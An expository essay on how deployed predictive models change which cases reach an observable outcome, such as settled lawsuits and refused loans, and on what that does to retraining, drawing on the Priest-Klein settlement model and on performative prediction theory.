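# When model predictions change which cases exist to learn from

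## How a prediction can remove the case that would have tested it

Banks, hospitals, courts and online platforms use statistical models to predict how a case will turn out, and people then act on the prediction. Their action can determine whether anyone learns if the prediction was right. When both sides of a lawsuit expect the defendant to lose, they may settle, so no judge rules on the claim. When a bank expects an applicant to default, it refuses the loan, so nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Developers then build the model's next version from the cases that are left. Legal scholars and computer scientists have both asked how this affects the model's mistakes, mostly without reading each other's work.

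Suppose there are 100 legal disputes. The plaintiff has a clearly winning case in 40 and a clearly losing one in 40, and the other 20 are close. A forecaster predicts who will win each dispute, and is right 95% of the time on the clear disputes and half the time on the close ones. If all 100 went to judgment, the forecaster would get 76 of the 80 clear disputes and 10 of the 20 close ones right, for an accuracy of 86%. But suppose both sides read the forecast before trial, and settle to save legal fees where it strongly favors one side. This removes the 80 clear disputes, so only the 20 close ones reach a judge. The forecaster gets 10 of those right, and its measured accuracy drops to 50%.

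The forecaster's method and its error rate on each kind of dispute are the same as before; only the mix of disputes that anyone can check has changed. The four clear disputes that a trial would have decided against the forecast settle along with the rest, so no court record will show those misses. This is a selection effect, a difference between the cases people observe and all the cases that arose, caused by how cases come to be observed. It matters even when only some of the clear disputes settle, and it grows fastest as the share that settles approaches 100%. If half the clear disputes settled, measured accuracy would be 80% (48 right out of 60). If nine in ten did, it would be about 63%.

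The accuracy figures in this count are close to measured ones, but its share of clear disputes is higher than the measured share. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, used 102,721 US civil cases to build and test a model that forecasts a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement at each filing. When the model gave a win more than 90% probability, it was right for 97% of documents, and when it was equally confident of a loss, it was right for 95%. Forecasts in the middle of the probability range were right about half the time. Only about one document in twenty received a forecast above 90% for either a win or a loss.

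Some clear cases end without settling. A defendant with no defence may never respond, in which case the court enters a default judgment, or a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Either way an outcome goes on record, so real courts lose fewer clear cases from the record than the count does. Only about a quarter of the most predictable documents that Lera and colleagues examined came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty. Part of this difference arises because a nearly certain forecast is usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement. They suggest that forecasts open to both sides could bring earlier settlement, but they did not test that.

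Their data do contain the same illusion, though. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a forecast puts all its probability on one outcome and about 1.10 when it spreads the probability evenly over three. Average entropy rose from roughly 0.77 for the earliest documents in a case to roughly 0.88 for the latest, as if lawsuits became harder to predict as they went on. Among cases of the same final length, it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84. The overall average rose because the clear cases ended early and the hard ones continued.

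### Training, labels and retraining

A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case, called features, into a forecast. Developers train the model by collecting past cases whose outcomes they know and adjusting the rule until its forecasts fit those outcomes as well as possible. The recorded outcome, such as a judgment, a repayment or a diagnosis, is called the label. Nobody knows the label when the decision is made, so the decision-maker uses the model's estimate instead (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). The simplest decision rule is a threshold. For example, a bank might lend if the predicted chance of repayment is above some level and refuse otherwise.

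Post-deployment data is everything recorded after a model is put to use, and the model has influenced it. Developers retrain models on newer data because laws, prices and habits change, and an old model becomes less accurate. In the count, a developer who retrained only on the latest judgments would have 20 close disputes and no clear ones.

### Missing cases, missing outcomes and altered outcomes

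People often run together three different things that a prediction can do to the data. Lending supplies an example of each.

- **The case never arises, or someone withdraws it.** A would-be borrower looks up the likely answer online, sees poor odds and does not apply. The bank has no file and cannot even count the people it is missing.
- **The case exists but nobody sees its outcome.** The borrower applies and the bank refuses. The application sits in the bank's records with every feature filled in and the label blank. Computer scientists call such data selective labels.
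- **The action changes the outcome.** The bank lends, but at a higher interest rate because the model predicted trouble, and the higher payments push the borrower into default. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use this example. The record looks complete, and it agrees with a forecast that helped to bring it about.

Changing an outcome can also make a good forecast look bad. A model flags a patient as likely to worsen, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient recovers. In the hospital's data, the flag then looks like a false alarm.

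These problems need different fixes. To learn about people who never applied, the bank has to look outside its own files. To learn about people it refused, it can lend to a few of them and see whether they repay. Neither step helps the bank learn how borrowers charged a higher interest rate would have done at the ordinary rate, because each new loan at the higher rate produces another outcome affected by that rate. For that, the bank needs comparable borrowers who got the ordinary rate.

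The cases on record can also be a selected sample before any model is used. Since a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, legal scholars have recognised that judged disputes are not a random sample and that close cases are the most likely to go to trial (Klerman and Lee, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*). Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, distinguish this problem from the one that prediction software creates when litigants react to its output. They call the second problem an instance of the economist Robert Lucas's critique, which holds that people who learn of a pattern change their behaviour, and the pattern may then disappear.

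An example from Engstrom and Gelbach shows how the two problems combine. Court A throws out 60% of injury claims at the first stage, and court B only 20%. Defendants learn this from software and all try to have their cases heard in A. Suppose each court originally had 100 claims and all of them now go to A. If the judges explain the gap, A will throw out 120 of the 200. If B simply had the stronger claims, A will throw out 80, and its dismissal rate will be 40% instead of the predicted 60%. No one can tell from the old records alone which will happen. Engstrom and Gelbach add that the process might also stabilize, with predictions that are correct partly because people act on them.

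### Five feedback loops

Engineers call it a feedback loop when a decision made with a model affects a later input to the same system. Pagan and colleagues classify these loops by which part of the process the decision affects.

In a sampling loop, the decision changes who turns up next. If a speech recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, and even more of its later training data comes from native speakers. An individual loop changes the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. A feature loop changes only what the system records about the person, such as a credit score that rises after they repay a loan. In a model loop, the decision controls which labelled cases are available for training or testing, so a lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans. An outcome loop changes the label before anyone records it, as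 when a higher interest rate affects whether a borrower repays, and it closes only if developers use that label again.

The borrower who never applies therefore belongs to the sampling loop, the refused applicant to the model loop and the overcharged one to the outcome loop. Lawsuits fit less neatly. A dispute that the parties drop before filing belongs to the sampling loop. If they file and then settle, the dispute belongs to the model loop because its outcome was forecast but no judgment followed, although the litigants, rather than the model's owner, kept it from reaching judgment. The individual and feature loops add a complication because they change the starting point for the next prediction. Lending can set off all five loops at once. The scheme had a place for every loop in the 24 papers used to check it, but it leaves room for finer divisions.

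### Compounding and correcting

Error here means the gap between the forecast probability and the true frequency. A 50% forecast for evenly matched disputes has no error in this sense, although picking a winner would be wrong half the time. Retraining compounds a bias if the error grows or becomes fixed over successive rounds, and corrects it if the error shrinks towards zero on all cases, seen and unseen.

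A feedback loop can correct a model's error or prolong it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend a single item to each of 1,000 users, and retrained its model after every round. In their feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks supplied better information, and after 50,000 steps the error was about zero. In the model loop, the platform saw a user's response only if it had shown that user the item. The error soon disappeared for the more interested group but lasted longer for the other. It eventually disappeared there too, because measurement noise happened to lift a few of that group's members over the recommendation threshold, which let the platform see their true responses.

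In another loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the outcome loop, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and withholding one lowered it by the same amount. The model started out unbiased, but retraining left its estimates of interest about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

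That last result is a problem for anyone who monitors a live system. The retrained model fitted the recorded clicks, so checking it against clicks would not have revealed the error. The programmers could see the error only because they had assigned every user a true level of interest, which a real platform's data doesn't include.

Suppose the developer in the example of the 100 disputes retrains the model each year on only the previous year's judgments. Suppose also that a model trained without any clear disputes gives every dispute even odds. (A model that extrapolated well from small differences among close disputes would do better.) If the parties rely on the forecast alone, even odds give them no reason to settle, so all 100 disputes go to court.

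| Year | Training data | Disputes judged | Right among those judged | Right if all 100 were judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 disputes, clear and close | 20 | 10 (50%) | 86 |
| 2 | 20 close disputes | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 |
| 3 | 100 disputes, clear and close | 20 | 10 (50%) | 86 |

Measured accuracy is 50% every year, while the model's error on clear disputes rises from zero to 45 percentage points and falls back to zero. Keeping the older judgments in the training data would prevent this error. Suppose instead that in year 2 the lawyers recognise clear disputes from experience and settle them whatever the model forecasts. Only the 20 close disputes then reach judgment, so the next model again has no clear disputes to train on and the 45-point error becomes permanent. Measured accuracy is still 50%. Accuracy on observed cases therefore cannot show whether errors are compounding or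 being corrected, even if it is measured for more years.

The usual safeguard, testing the model on data held back from training, does not help either, because developers split the data after the filter has removed cases. Pagan and colleagues note that a newly labelled case usually goes at random into the training or the test portion, so past decisions can skew both. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, make the same point about platforms that test on the reactions to their own recommendations.

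### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for the general case in which a deployed model changes the distribution it predicts. Mathematical theory can establish when repeated retraining settles on a stable model and whether that model is a good one, but only given assumptions about how strongly people respond, which have to come from outside the theory. In a simulation, the programmer knows the outcome of every case, including the hidden ones, but the results depend on the programmer's own assumptions, such as the one in the platform example that neglected users leave.

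Records from courts, hospitals and police forces show how people respond to predictions in practice, but they lack the outcomes of the cases that a prediction removed. Researchers need another way to learn about those outcomes, such as from appeals or from a period before the model came into use. A randomised experiment, which gives the forecast to some people and withholds it from others, can show whether the forecast itself changed who settled or what happened next. One such trial covers only one round, so it gives little evidence about the effects of repeated retraining. Exploration gives the most direct evidence on refused cases. The decision-maker deliberately accepts some cases that the model would reject and records how they turn out, though a lender that does this loses money on the bad loans.

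Researchers have rarely tested fixes for bias over several rounds of model updates. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for methods of reducing bias that had been tested in a simulation or on live users while the model kept updating. They found 24, of which 22 dealt with recommender systems. The live trials mostly measured performance, such as how often users clicked on what the system showed them.

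## Legal theory: which disputes reach judgment

Even without software, the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit each forecast who would win at trial. Economists explain settlement by comparing those forecasts. If the most the defendant would pay to avoid a trial is more than the least the plaintiff would accept instead of one, both gain by settling for a sum in between. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed this account in the early 1970s. Priest and Klein used it in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) to work out which disputes are left for a judge.

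Write Pp for the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, Pd for the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and J for the damages. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, and S is what settling would cost them together. The case goes to trial if

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J.

The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is than the defendant. The right side is the money that settling saves, as a share of the damages. Suppose the damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $12,000 and settling costs each side $2,000. The threshold is 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 60%, the plaintiff will take anything above $60,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $70,000, so they settle. If the defendant instead puts it at 40%, the most the defendant will pay is $50,000, so they go to trial.

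The size of a settlement depends on the strength of the case, but whether the parties settle at all depends on how much they disagree about that strength. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett (2025) give the example of two parties who agree that the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning $1 million. They would probably settle for about $800,000.

The inequality also assumes that people always reach a deal when one is possible, which Klerman and Lee call much less obvious than the converse. The threshold is also hard to measure. Priest and Klein put it at one third, the share of winnings that American plaintiffs' lawyers usually take as a fee. Klerman and Lee object that a client on a simple one-third fee pays it whether or not the case settles, so the fee doesn't show how much settling saves.

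Generative AI could affect settlement without forecasting anything, by making trials cheaper. *AI and the law* (2024) analyzes this effect with the same kind of settlement range. In its example, software that cut each side's trial costs from $12,000 to $7,000 would lower the threshold for going to trial from 20 points to 10. More disputes would then go to trial, which is the opposite of the effect of better agreement about who will win.

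### Disputes on a line

To explain which disputes produce a disagreement of 20 points, Priest and Klein start from facts rather than probabilities. They represent each dispute as a point y on a line, ordered by how far the defendant fell short of what the law requires, and the legal standard as a fixed point y∗. The plaintiff wins every dispute to the right of y∗ and loses every dispute to the left, so someone who knew all the facts would always know who would win. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates this with a traffic accident, where y is the driver's speed and y∗ is a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. A driver who was going faster than the limit is liable.

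Both sides know the speed limit, y∗, but neither knows the driver's true speed. Each estimates it with an independent error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, here 5 miles per hour. Since each side knows that its estimate may be off, it works out a probability that the driver was over the limit. The plaintiff's probability is Pp = Φ((yp − y∗)/σ), where yp is the plaintiff's estimate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The defendant's formula is the same, with yd in place of yp.

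Klerman and Lee compare two cases in which the two sides' estimates of the speed differ by one standard deviation, or 5 miles per hour. In the first, the plaintiff's estimate is at the speed limit of 30, which gives the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning, and the defendant's estimate is 25, which gives the plaintiff a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, and the case goes to trial. In the second, both estimates are 10 miles per hour lower. The plaintiff's estimate of 20 gives a 2.2% chance and the defendant's estimate of 15 gives 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points, so they settle. They also settle when both estimates are far above the limit, because both sides then expect the plaintiff to win.

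This is why close cases go to trial more often in the model. It is also why Priest and Klein used a line. If they had started from a true probability and added errors of a fixed size, some estimates would have fallen below 0% or above 100%.

### Five hypotheses

Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. Thirty-two years later, in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) separated the claims and tested most of them with mathematical proofs. The table gives the five claims that Lee and Klerman discuss in their 2025 review of the field.

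| Hypothesis | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | Proved, if the stakes are equal |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if both sides are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes |
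| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved, as errors shrink towards zero |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the judges | False |

The proofs hold for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and positive everywhere on the line. Continuity matters for the fifty-percent limit. As σ shrinks, trials come from a narrower stretch of the line around y∗. A continuous distribution is nearly flat over a short enough stretch, so about as many disputes lie just above the standard as just below it.

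Over a wider range around the legal standard, the mix of winning and losing claims can be uneven, and then the fifty-percent bias can fail. Suppose there are 100 disputes, of which the plaintiff would win 50. Forty of the losing claims are close to the standard, but only ten of the winning ones are, because most of the liable defendants behaved outrageously. If one in five close disputes of each kind goes to trial and the rest settle, the trials produce eight losses and two wins for plaintiffs. Plaintiffs then win 20% of trials, although they would have won half of all the disputes.

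Unequal stakes change the inequality. Suppose a doctor who loses at trial would lose twice the damages, because the verdict would also harm her reputation. The left side becomes Pp − 2Pd. If the plaintiff puts his chance of winning at 70% and the doctor puts it at 40%, the left side is negative and they settle. If their estimates are 35% and 5%, they still disagree by 30 points, but the left side is 25 points and they go to trial. The doctor therefore settles cases she thinks she has a substantial chance of losing and fights those she is confident of winning.

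If true, the no-inferences hypothesis would be the most worrying of the five for anyone who trains a model on judgments. Priest and Klein believed it because they thought the real world was close to the limit, since only about 1% of American cases went to trial and they took the other 99% to be settlements. But judges end many cases on motions, without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and report that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. Selection is then only partial, and win rates still change when the law does.

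Lee and Klerman report that a change in the law that favors plaintiffs can lower their win rate at trial rather than raise it, if both sides judge the case accurately enough and take the overall mix of disputes into account.

### When one side knows more

Most later models of settlement drop the assumption that both sides make errors of the same kind. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, one side knows the true chance of winning and the other knows only how such chances are distributed. The less informed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

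For example, suppose the defendant knows the plaintiff's exact chance of winning, the plaintiff knows only that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally common, and the costs are the same as before. The plaintiff's best settlement demand is then $90,000. Defendants with at least an 80% chance of losing pay it, and the rest go to trial. Plaintiffs therefore win 40% of trials, compared with the 50% they would win if every dispute were tried.

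So trials are still a selected sample, but the selection doesn't push the win rate towards 50%. In the example, the win rate is the plaintiffs' average chance of winning against the defendants who refuse to pay, so a different mix of defendants would change it. Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often, and Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that "any frequency of plaintiff victory at trial is possible". Klerman and Lee add that neither result directly refutes the fifty-percent limit, because in these models the uninformed side's errors never shrink to zero.

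A developer would care which clear cases the record lacks. In the Priest-Klein model, the record has few clear winners or clear losers. In Bebchuk's, it has every hopeless claim and no near-certain winners, or the reverse if the plaintiff is the informed side. A predictive model trained on the second kind of record would have plenty of examples at one extreme and none at the other.

Klerman and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that one side knows everything. A dismissed worker who sues for discrimination may know more about how her supervisor treated her, while the employer knows more about how her work compared with that of others, and each knows something about both. In their model, both sides have partial information about the same facts and bargain under specified rules. When one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, close cases are again the most likely to go to trial,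 but the win rate favors the side that makes the offer. A plaintiff who makes the offer settles nearly all the cases they would probably lose, along with the near-certain wins, and takes to trial the ones they are likely but not certain to win.

They also tried a procedure in which each side submits a secret figure and the case settles at the midpoint if the defendant's figure is at least as high as the plaintiff's. This procedure has several equilibria. Close cases go to trial more often when the two sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard, and the win rate can then be 50%, but it can be far from 50% when one side bargains harder.

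The prediction that close cases go to trial is therefore more robust than the prediction of a 50% win rate, though it still depends on how information is divided. In all these models, both parties litigate, but as Lera and colleagues point out, many defendants in clear cases do not.

### Better private estimates on both sides

Predictive software can affect the inequality in three ways, depending on who has the forecast. The consequences given here are deductions from the Priest-Klein model, and neither Priest and Klein nor Klerman and Lee published them.

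Suppose first that each side buys its own software, and that the two programs make independent errors. The software then only reduces σ. The table shows how accident disputes change when the standard deviation of each side's errors falls from 5 miles per hour to 2.5, with the threshold still at 20 points.

| True speed (limit 30) | Go to trial, errors of 5 mph | Go to trial, errors of 2.5 mph |
|---|---|---|
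| 30 | 32% | 32% |
| 25 or 35 | 24% | 9% |
| 20 or 40 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 15 or 45 | 1% | practically none |

The top row stays the same however small σ is, because when the true speed is exactly at the limit, each side's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance that the plaintiff's probability exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 points is therefore (1 − 0.2)²/2, or 32%. At every other speed, better estimates lead to fewer trials. If disputes are spread evenly along the line, halving σ halves the total number of trials.

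This doesn't necessarily harm a model that learns from the judgments. The record loses its clear cases but keeps as many disputes right at the standard as before, and these show where the standard is. A program that treats higher speeds as worse could locate the 30-mile limit from judgments between 25 and 35, and would then forecast a case at 60 correctly without having seen one. Without that ordering built in, it would have to guess the outcome at 60. Real cases involve many facts, and the developer isn't given the right ordering, so the harm from the missing cases depends a lot on how well the model extrapolates.

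### One forecast that both sides share

If both sides read the same forecast and believe it, Pp and Pd are equal and the left side of the inequality is zero. The case then settles as long as a trial costs more than a settlement, even if the forecast is wrong. If the plaintiff's real chance is 50% and the software puts it at 90%, the defendant settles for about $90,000 instead of about $50,000, and there is no judgment that could reveal the mistake.

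A forecast can reduce trials even if the two sides only partly believe it. If each side gives the forecast a weight w and its own opinion a weight 1 − w, the forecast adds the same amount to both probabilities, so the difference between them is 1 − w times the gap between the private opinions. With a weight of one half, the private opinions must differ by more than 40 points before the sides go to trial, and the share of disputes at the standard that go to trial falls from 32% to 18%. With a weight of 0.8 or more, no private disagreement is large enough to cause a trial, so every case settles.

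The software's prediction doesn't affect whether the parties settle. Suppose both lawyers privately think the plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning, but the software predicts 90%. They will settle just as readily as if it had predicted 10%, though for more money, so even a mistake they both suspect never reaches a judge.

The inequality also complicates the example of the 100 disputes, in which the 20 close ones went to court because the forecast did not strongly favor either side. If both sides fully accepted a forecast of even odds, they would settle those disputes too, for about half the damages. The close disputes reach court only if the two sides disregard an uninformative forecast and rely on their own conflicting opinions.

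The cancellation also requires the two sides to trust the forecast about equally. Suppose both privately think the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning, and the software puts it at 90%. If the plaintiff believes the forecast because he likes it and the defendant ignores it, their estimates are now 40 points apart and the case goes to trial, where the judge's ruling tests the forecast. How often forecasts push the two sides apart is an empirical question. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's beliefs closer together.

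Game theorists have long raised a related objection, that the two sides in the Priest-Klein model never talk to each other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree once their current estimates are common knowledge. By that argument, honest conversation would settle every case. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear what would induce both sides to reveal their estimates truthfully. A shared forecast avoids part of this difficulty because neither side has to trust the other's estimate, but it does not reveal what each side privately knows about the facts.

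The weight on a shared forecast may vary from case to case, partly because AI may help more with some kinds of dispute than others. *A complexity science approach to law and governance* (Vivo, Katz and Ruhl, 2024) summarizes an essay by Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon that distinguishes disputes over the facts, over which rule applies, and over how a rule applies to agreed facts. Niblett and Yoon expect AI to help mainly with the third kind. Past judgments may show how courts treat drivers who were going 35, but not how fast a particular driver was going. Other software might help with the facts, though. Casey and Niblett imagine a program that reads a blurred licence plate and gives an 80% chance that it belongs to the defendant's driver.

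If Niblett and Yoon are right, shared forecasts would mostly remove disputes about how rules apply to known facts. Legal prediction software performs best on those disputes and can learn most from their judgments. The remaining trials would depend more on contested evidence.

### A forecast that only one side holds

Suppose only the defendant's insurer has the software, and its predictions are always right. Pd is then 100% for every claim the plaintiff would win and 0% for every other claim. The plaintiff can't be more optimistic than 100%, so all the winning claims settle. A losing claim goes to trial whenever the plaintiff's own estimate is above 20%. If disputes lie evenly along the line, there are only about 7% fewer trials than before anyone had the software, but plaintiffs lose all of them.

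Real software makes mistakes, and their direction determines whether a judgment exposes them. If the insurer's forecast wrongly gives a strong claim a 10% chance of winning, the insurer offers too little, the plaintiff refuses, and the judgment exposes the error. If the forecast wrongly gives a weak claim a 90% chance, the insurer offers a generous sum and the plaintiff accepts, so no judgment reveals the mistake. Retraining on judgments would therefore correct the insurer's overconfidence but not its excessive pessimism. Similarly, a bank that refuses good borrowers never sees that they would have repaid.

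This assumes that the plaintiff learns nothing from the insurer's behavior. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models what happens when the plaintiff does. Either side can buy a perfect prediction of the trial's outcome from a supplier and prove to the other side what it was. Buyers show favorable predictions and hide unfavorable ones. But if the other side knows about the purchase, it infers from the buyer's silence that the prediction was unfavorable to the buyer, so both sides end up knowing the outcome.

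Suppose both sides give a $100,000 claim a 50% chance of success, and a trial would cost the defendant $30,000 and the plaintiff $10,000. Under Gans's formulas, they settle for $60,000 without a prediction of who would win, because the defendant has more to save by avoiding a trial. With the prediction, they settle for $110,000 if the plaintiff would win, and the plaintiff drops the case otherwise, for an average of $55,000. The defendant would therefore pay up to $5,000 for the prediction, and the plaintiff would pay nothing. But nobody buys it, because the two sides do better by settling first and saving the fee. Gans suggests that suppliers would have to sell subscriptions instead of charging for each case.

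The result changes when the two sides start with different beliefs, each optimistic about winning. If their trial costs differ enough, one of them buys the prediction, which removes the disagreement, and they settle. Some of these cases would otherwise have gone to trial and produced a judgment. Losing those judgments does not reduce accuracy in Gans's model, because the prediction there is never wrong. If people only believed it was never wrong, they would settle just as readily, and its errors would stay hidden, as a shared forecast's errors do.

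A plaintiff who knows that an insurer subscribes to a prediction service can probably infer less from the insurer's silence, because the insurer may not have run this particular claim through the service. The insurer may therefore keep more of its advantage than it does in Gans's model.

### Would worse forecasts bring cases back?

Stiglitz, a Cornell law professor who trained a model to forecast Supreme Court votes, considers what happens to the law when more cases settle. Courts revise old rules only when someone brings a case that lets them, and such a case often looks likely to lose under the existing rules. A predictive model would plausibly have forecast defeat in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American schools, and even Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, had doubts. Stiglitz thinks that most legal learning comes from less famous cases, in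 which a court explains why an earlier decision does not quite fit the new facts. He expects forecasts to slow this learning but not stop it.

Fewer judgments also mean fewer written opinions, and so a less detailed body of law. Stiglitz argues that because prediction models train on those opinions, their training data may get worse and make their forecasts less accurate. He suggests a possible equilibrium in which forecasts become so poor that people misjudge their chances and go to court more often, and the new judgments supply the missing detail. He does not model this equilibrium, and he warns that it might not be healthy.

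Under the Priest-Klein inequality, worse forecasts bring cases back only if they make the two sides disagree. A bad forecast that both sides trust leads to settlement just as well as a good one. The cycle can therefore reach a balance only if people notice that the forecasts have worsened and give them less weight. In the accident example, no disputes at the standard go to trial when the forecast has a weight of 0.8, but 18% would at a weight of 0.5 and 32% would if people ignored the forecast. Judgments are the obvious evidence of a forecast's accuracy, and they are missing because the disputes settled.

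Competition between suppliers could help. If plaintiffs rely on one program and defendants on another, a mistake by either program can make their predictions differ and send the case to trial. A program that everybody uses has no such check, unless lawyers learn from experience to distrust it.

When people stop trusting the forecast, they go back to their own estimates. In the Priest-Klein model, they then settle nearly all the clear disputes, so it is mostly close cases that return to court. That may be enough for Stiglitz's purpose, since close cases are the ones that clarify the law. It is less help to a developer whose model no longer predicts clear cases accurately. This matches the version of the 100-dispute example in which lawyers settled the clear cases from experience and the model's error became permanent, although a model that extrapolated well from the close cases would avoid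 that error.

Cases like *Brown* may be more likely to reach judgment than this reasoning suggests, because the plaintiffs wanted a ruling and not just money. Suppose a plaintiff values winning at five times the damages, and both sides accept a forecast that the claim has a 10% chance of winning. The left side of the inequality is then 5 × 10% − 10%, or 40 points, which is above the threshold of 20, so the case goes to trial even though the two sides agree on the odds. A plaintiff with the same claim who wants only the damages would settle for about $10,000, and the court would not get to reconsider the rule.

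Stiglitz would also let courts manage how predictable they are. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. names the judges for a case about two months before the hearing, a practice it adopted hoping to encourage settlements. Some other appeals courts wait until the morning of the hearing. Later disclosure would make forecasts worse, but it would lead more cases to judgment only to the extent that the two sides guess differently. If both sides are equally unsure who the judges will be, they can still agree on the odds and settle.

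More trials would not help if judges followed the forecast. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice John Roberts worries that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Casey and Niblett consider a court that rules for the plaintiff whenever software predicts a greater than 50% chance of winning. A $1 million claim with a predicted 80% chance of winning would then settle for nearly the full amount, and one with a 20% chance would be worth nothing. Any case that reached such a court would end as the software predicted, so a developer who retrained on those judgments would be fitting the new model to the old model's output, including its mistakes.

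## Theory of retraining when the model changes the data

A court that always rules as the software predicts is an extreme case. Most forecasts move the outcome only partway toward the prediction, and some move it away. Researchers who study performative prediction ask what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model whose predictions affect outcomes in these ways. Their basic theory assumes that the developer sees every case and every outcome, so the only difficulty is that each new model changes the data.

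Economists raised the problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a public forecast would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), explains how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, then a plot of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side. The curve must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. At least one forecast therefore comes true after publication, although the proof doesn't provide a way to find it.

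### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a website publishes a single forecast θ each year for average attendance at music festivals, in thousands. The first forecast is 0, and each later one is the average attendance from the year before. Average attendance is 10 + εθ, so each extra thousand in the forecast changes attendance by ε thousand.

| ε | Forecasts after each round of retraining | Long run |
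|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | Rises to 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … | Oscillates towards 6.67 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, … | Grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, people like a crowd and the forecast is self-fulfilling, so a forecast of 20 brings 20 people. With ε = −0.5, people avoid crowds and the forecast is self-defeating. A high forecast keeps people away, which makes the next forecast low, but the swings halve each year. With ε = 1.2, every forecast brings more people than predicted, so the forecasts grow without limit. In a real town, the straight-line rule would stop holding once there were no more visitors to draw.

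The forecast that equals the attendance it produces is 10/(1 − ε), and each round of retraining multiplies the published forecast's distance from this value by ε. With ε = 1.2, the value is −50, an impossible attendance, and retraining moves the forecast away from it anyway. With ε = 1, no such value exists, and the website publishes 10, 20, 30 and so on.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name, extended this reasoning from a single number to a model with any number of parameters, again written θ. Its main device is the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying the model θ. Deploying the same model always produces the same distribution.

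A loss function scores each forecast against its outcome, for example by squaring the error. R(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D.

- The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces, R(θ, D(θ)).
- A model θS is performatively stable if R(θS, D(θS)) ≤ R(θ, D(θS)) for every θ. No other model fits its data better, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A model θO is performatively optimal if R(θO, D(θO)) ≤ R(θ, D(θ)) for every θ. No other model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce.

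The last two differ only in the data on the right-hand side. A test of stability compares all models on the current data, while a test of optimality compares each model on the data it would produce. In the festival example with ε = 0.5, a forecast of 20 is stable, and it is also optimal if the forecast changes only the average attendance and not how much attendance varies around that average.

### When retraining converges

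Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. The three letters measure different things.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves, so similar cases pull the model in similar directions. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be bowl-shaped, with a slope that rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom.

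The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If the models start d apart, their datasets differ by at most εd. The model that best fits the first dataset is at the minimum of that dataset's loss, where the slope is zero. Switching to the second dataset changes the slope at that point by at most εβd. The slope of the second loss rises by at least γ per unit of distance from its own minimum, so that minimum is at most εβd/γ away. Retraining therefore turns two models that were d apart into two that are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, the gap between the current model and the stable one shrinks every round. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

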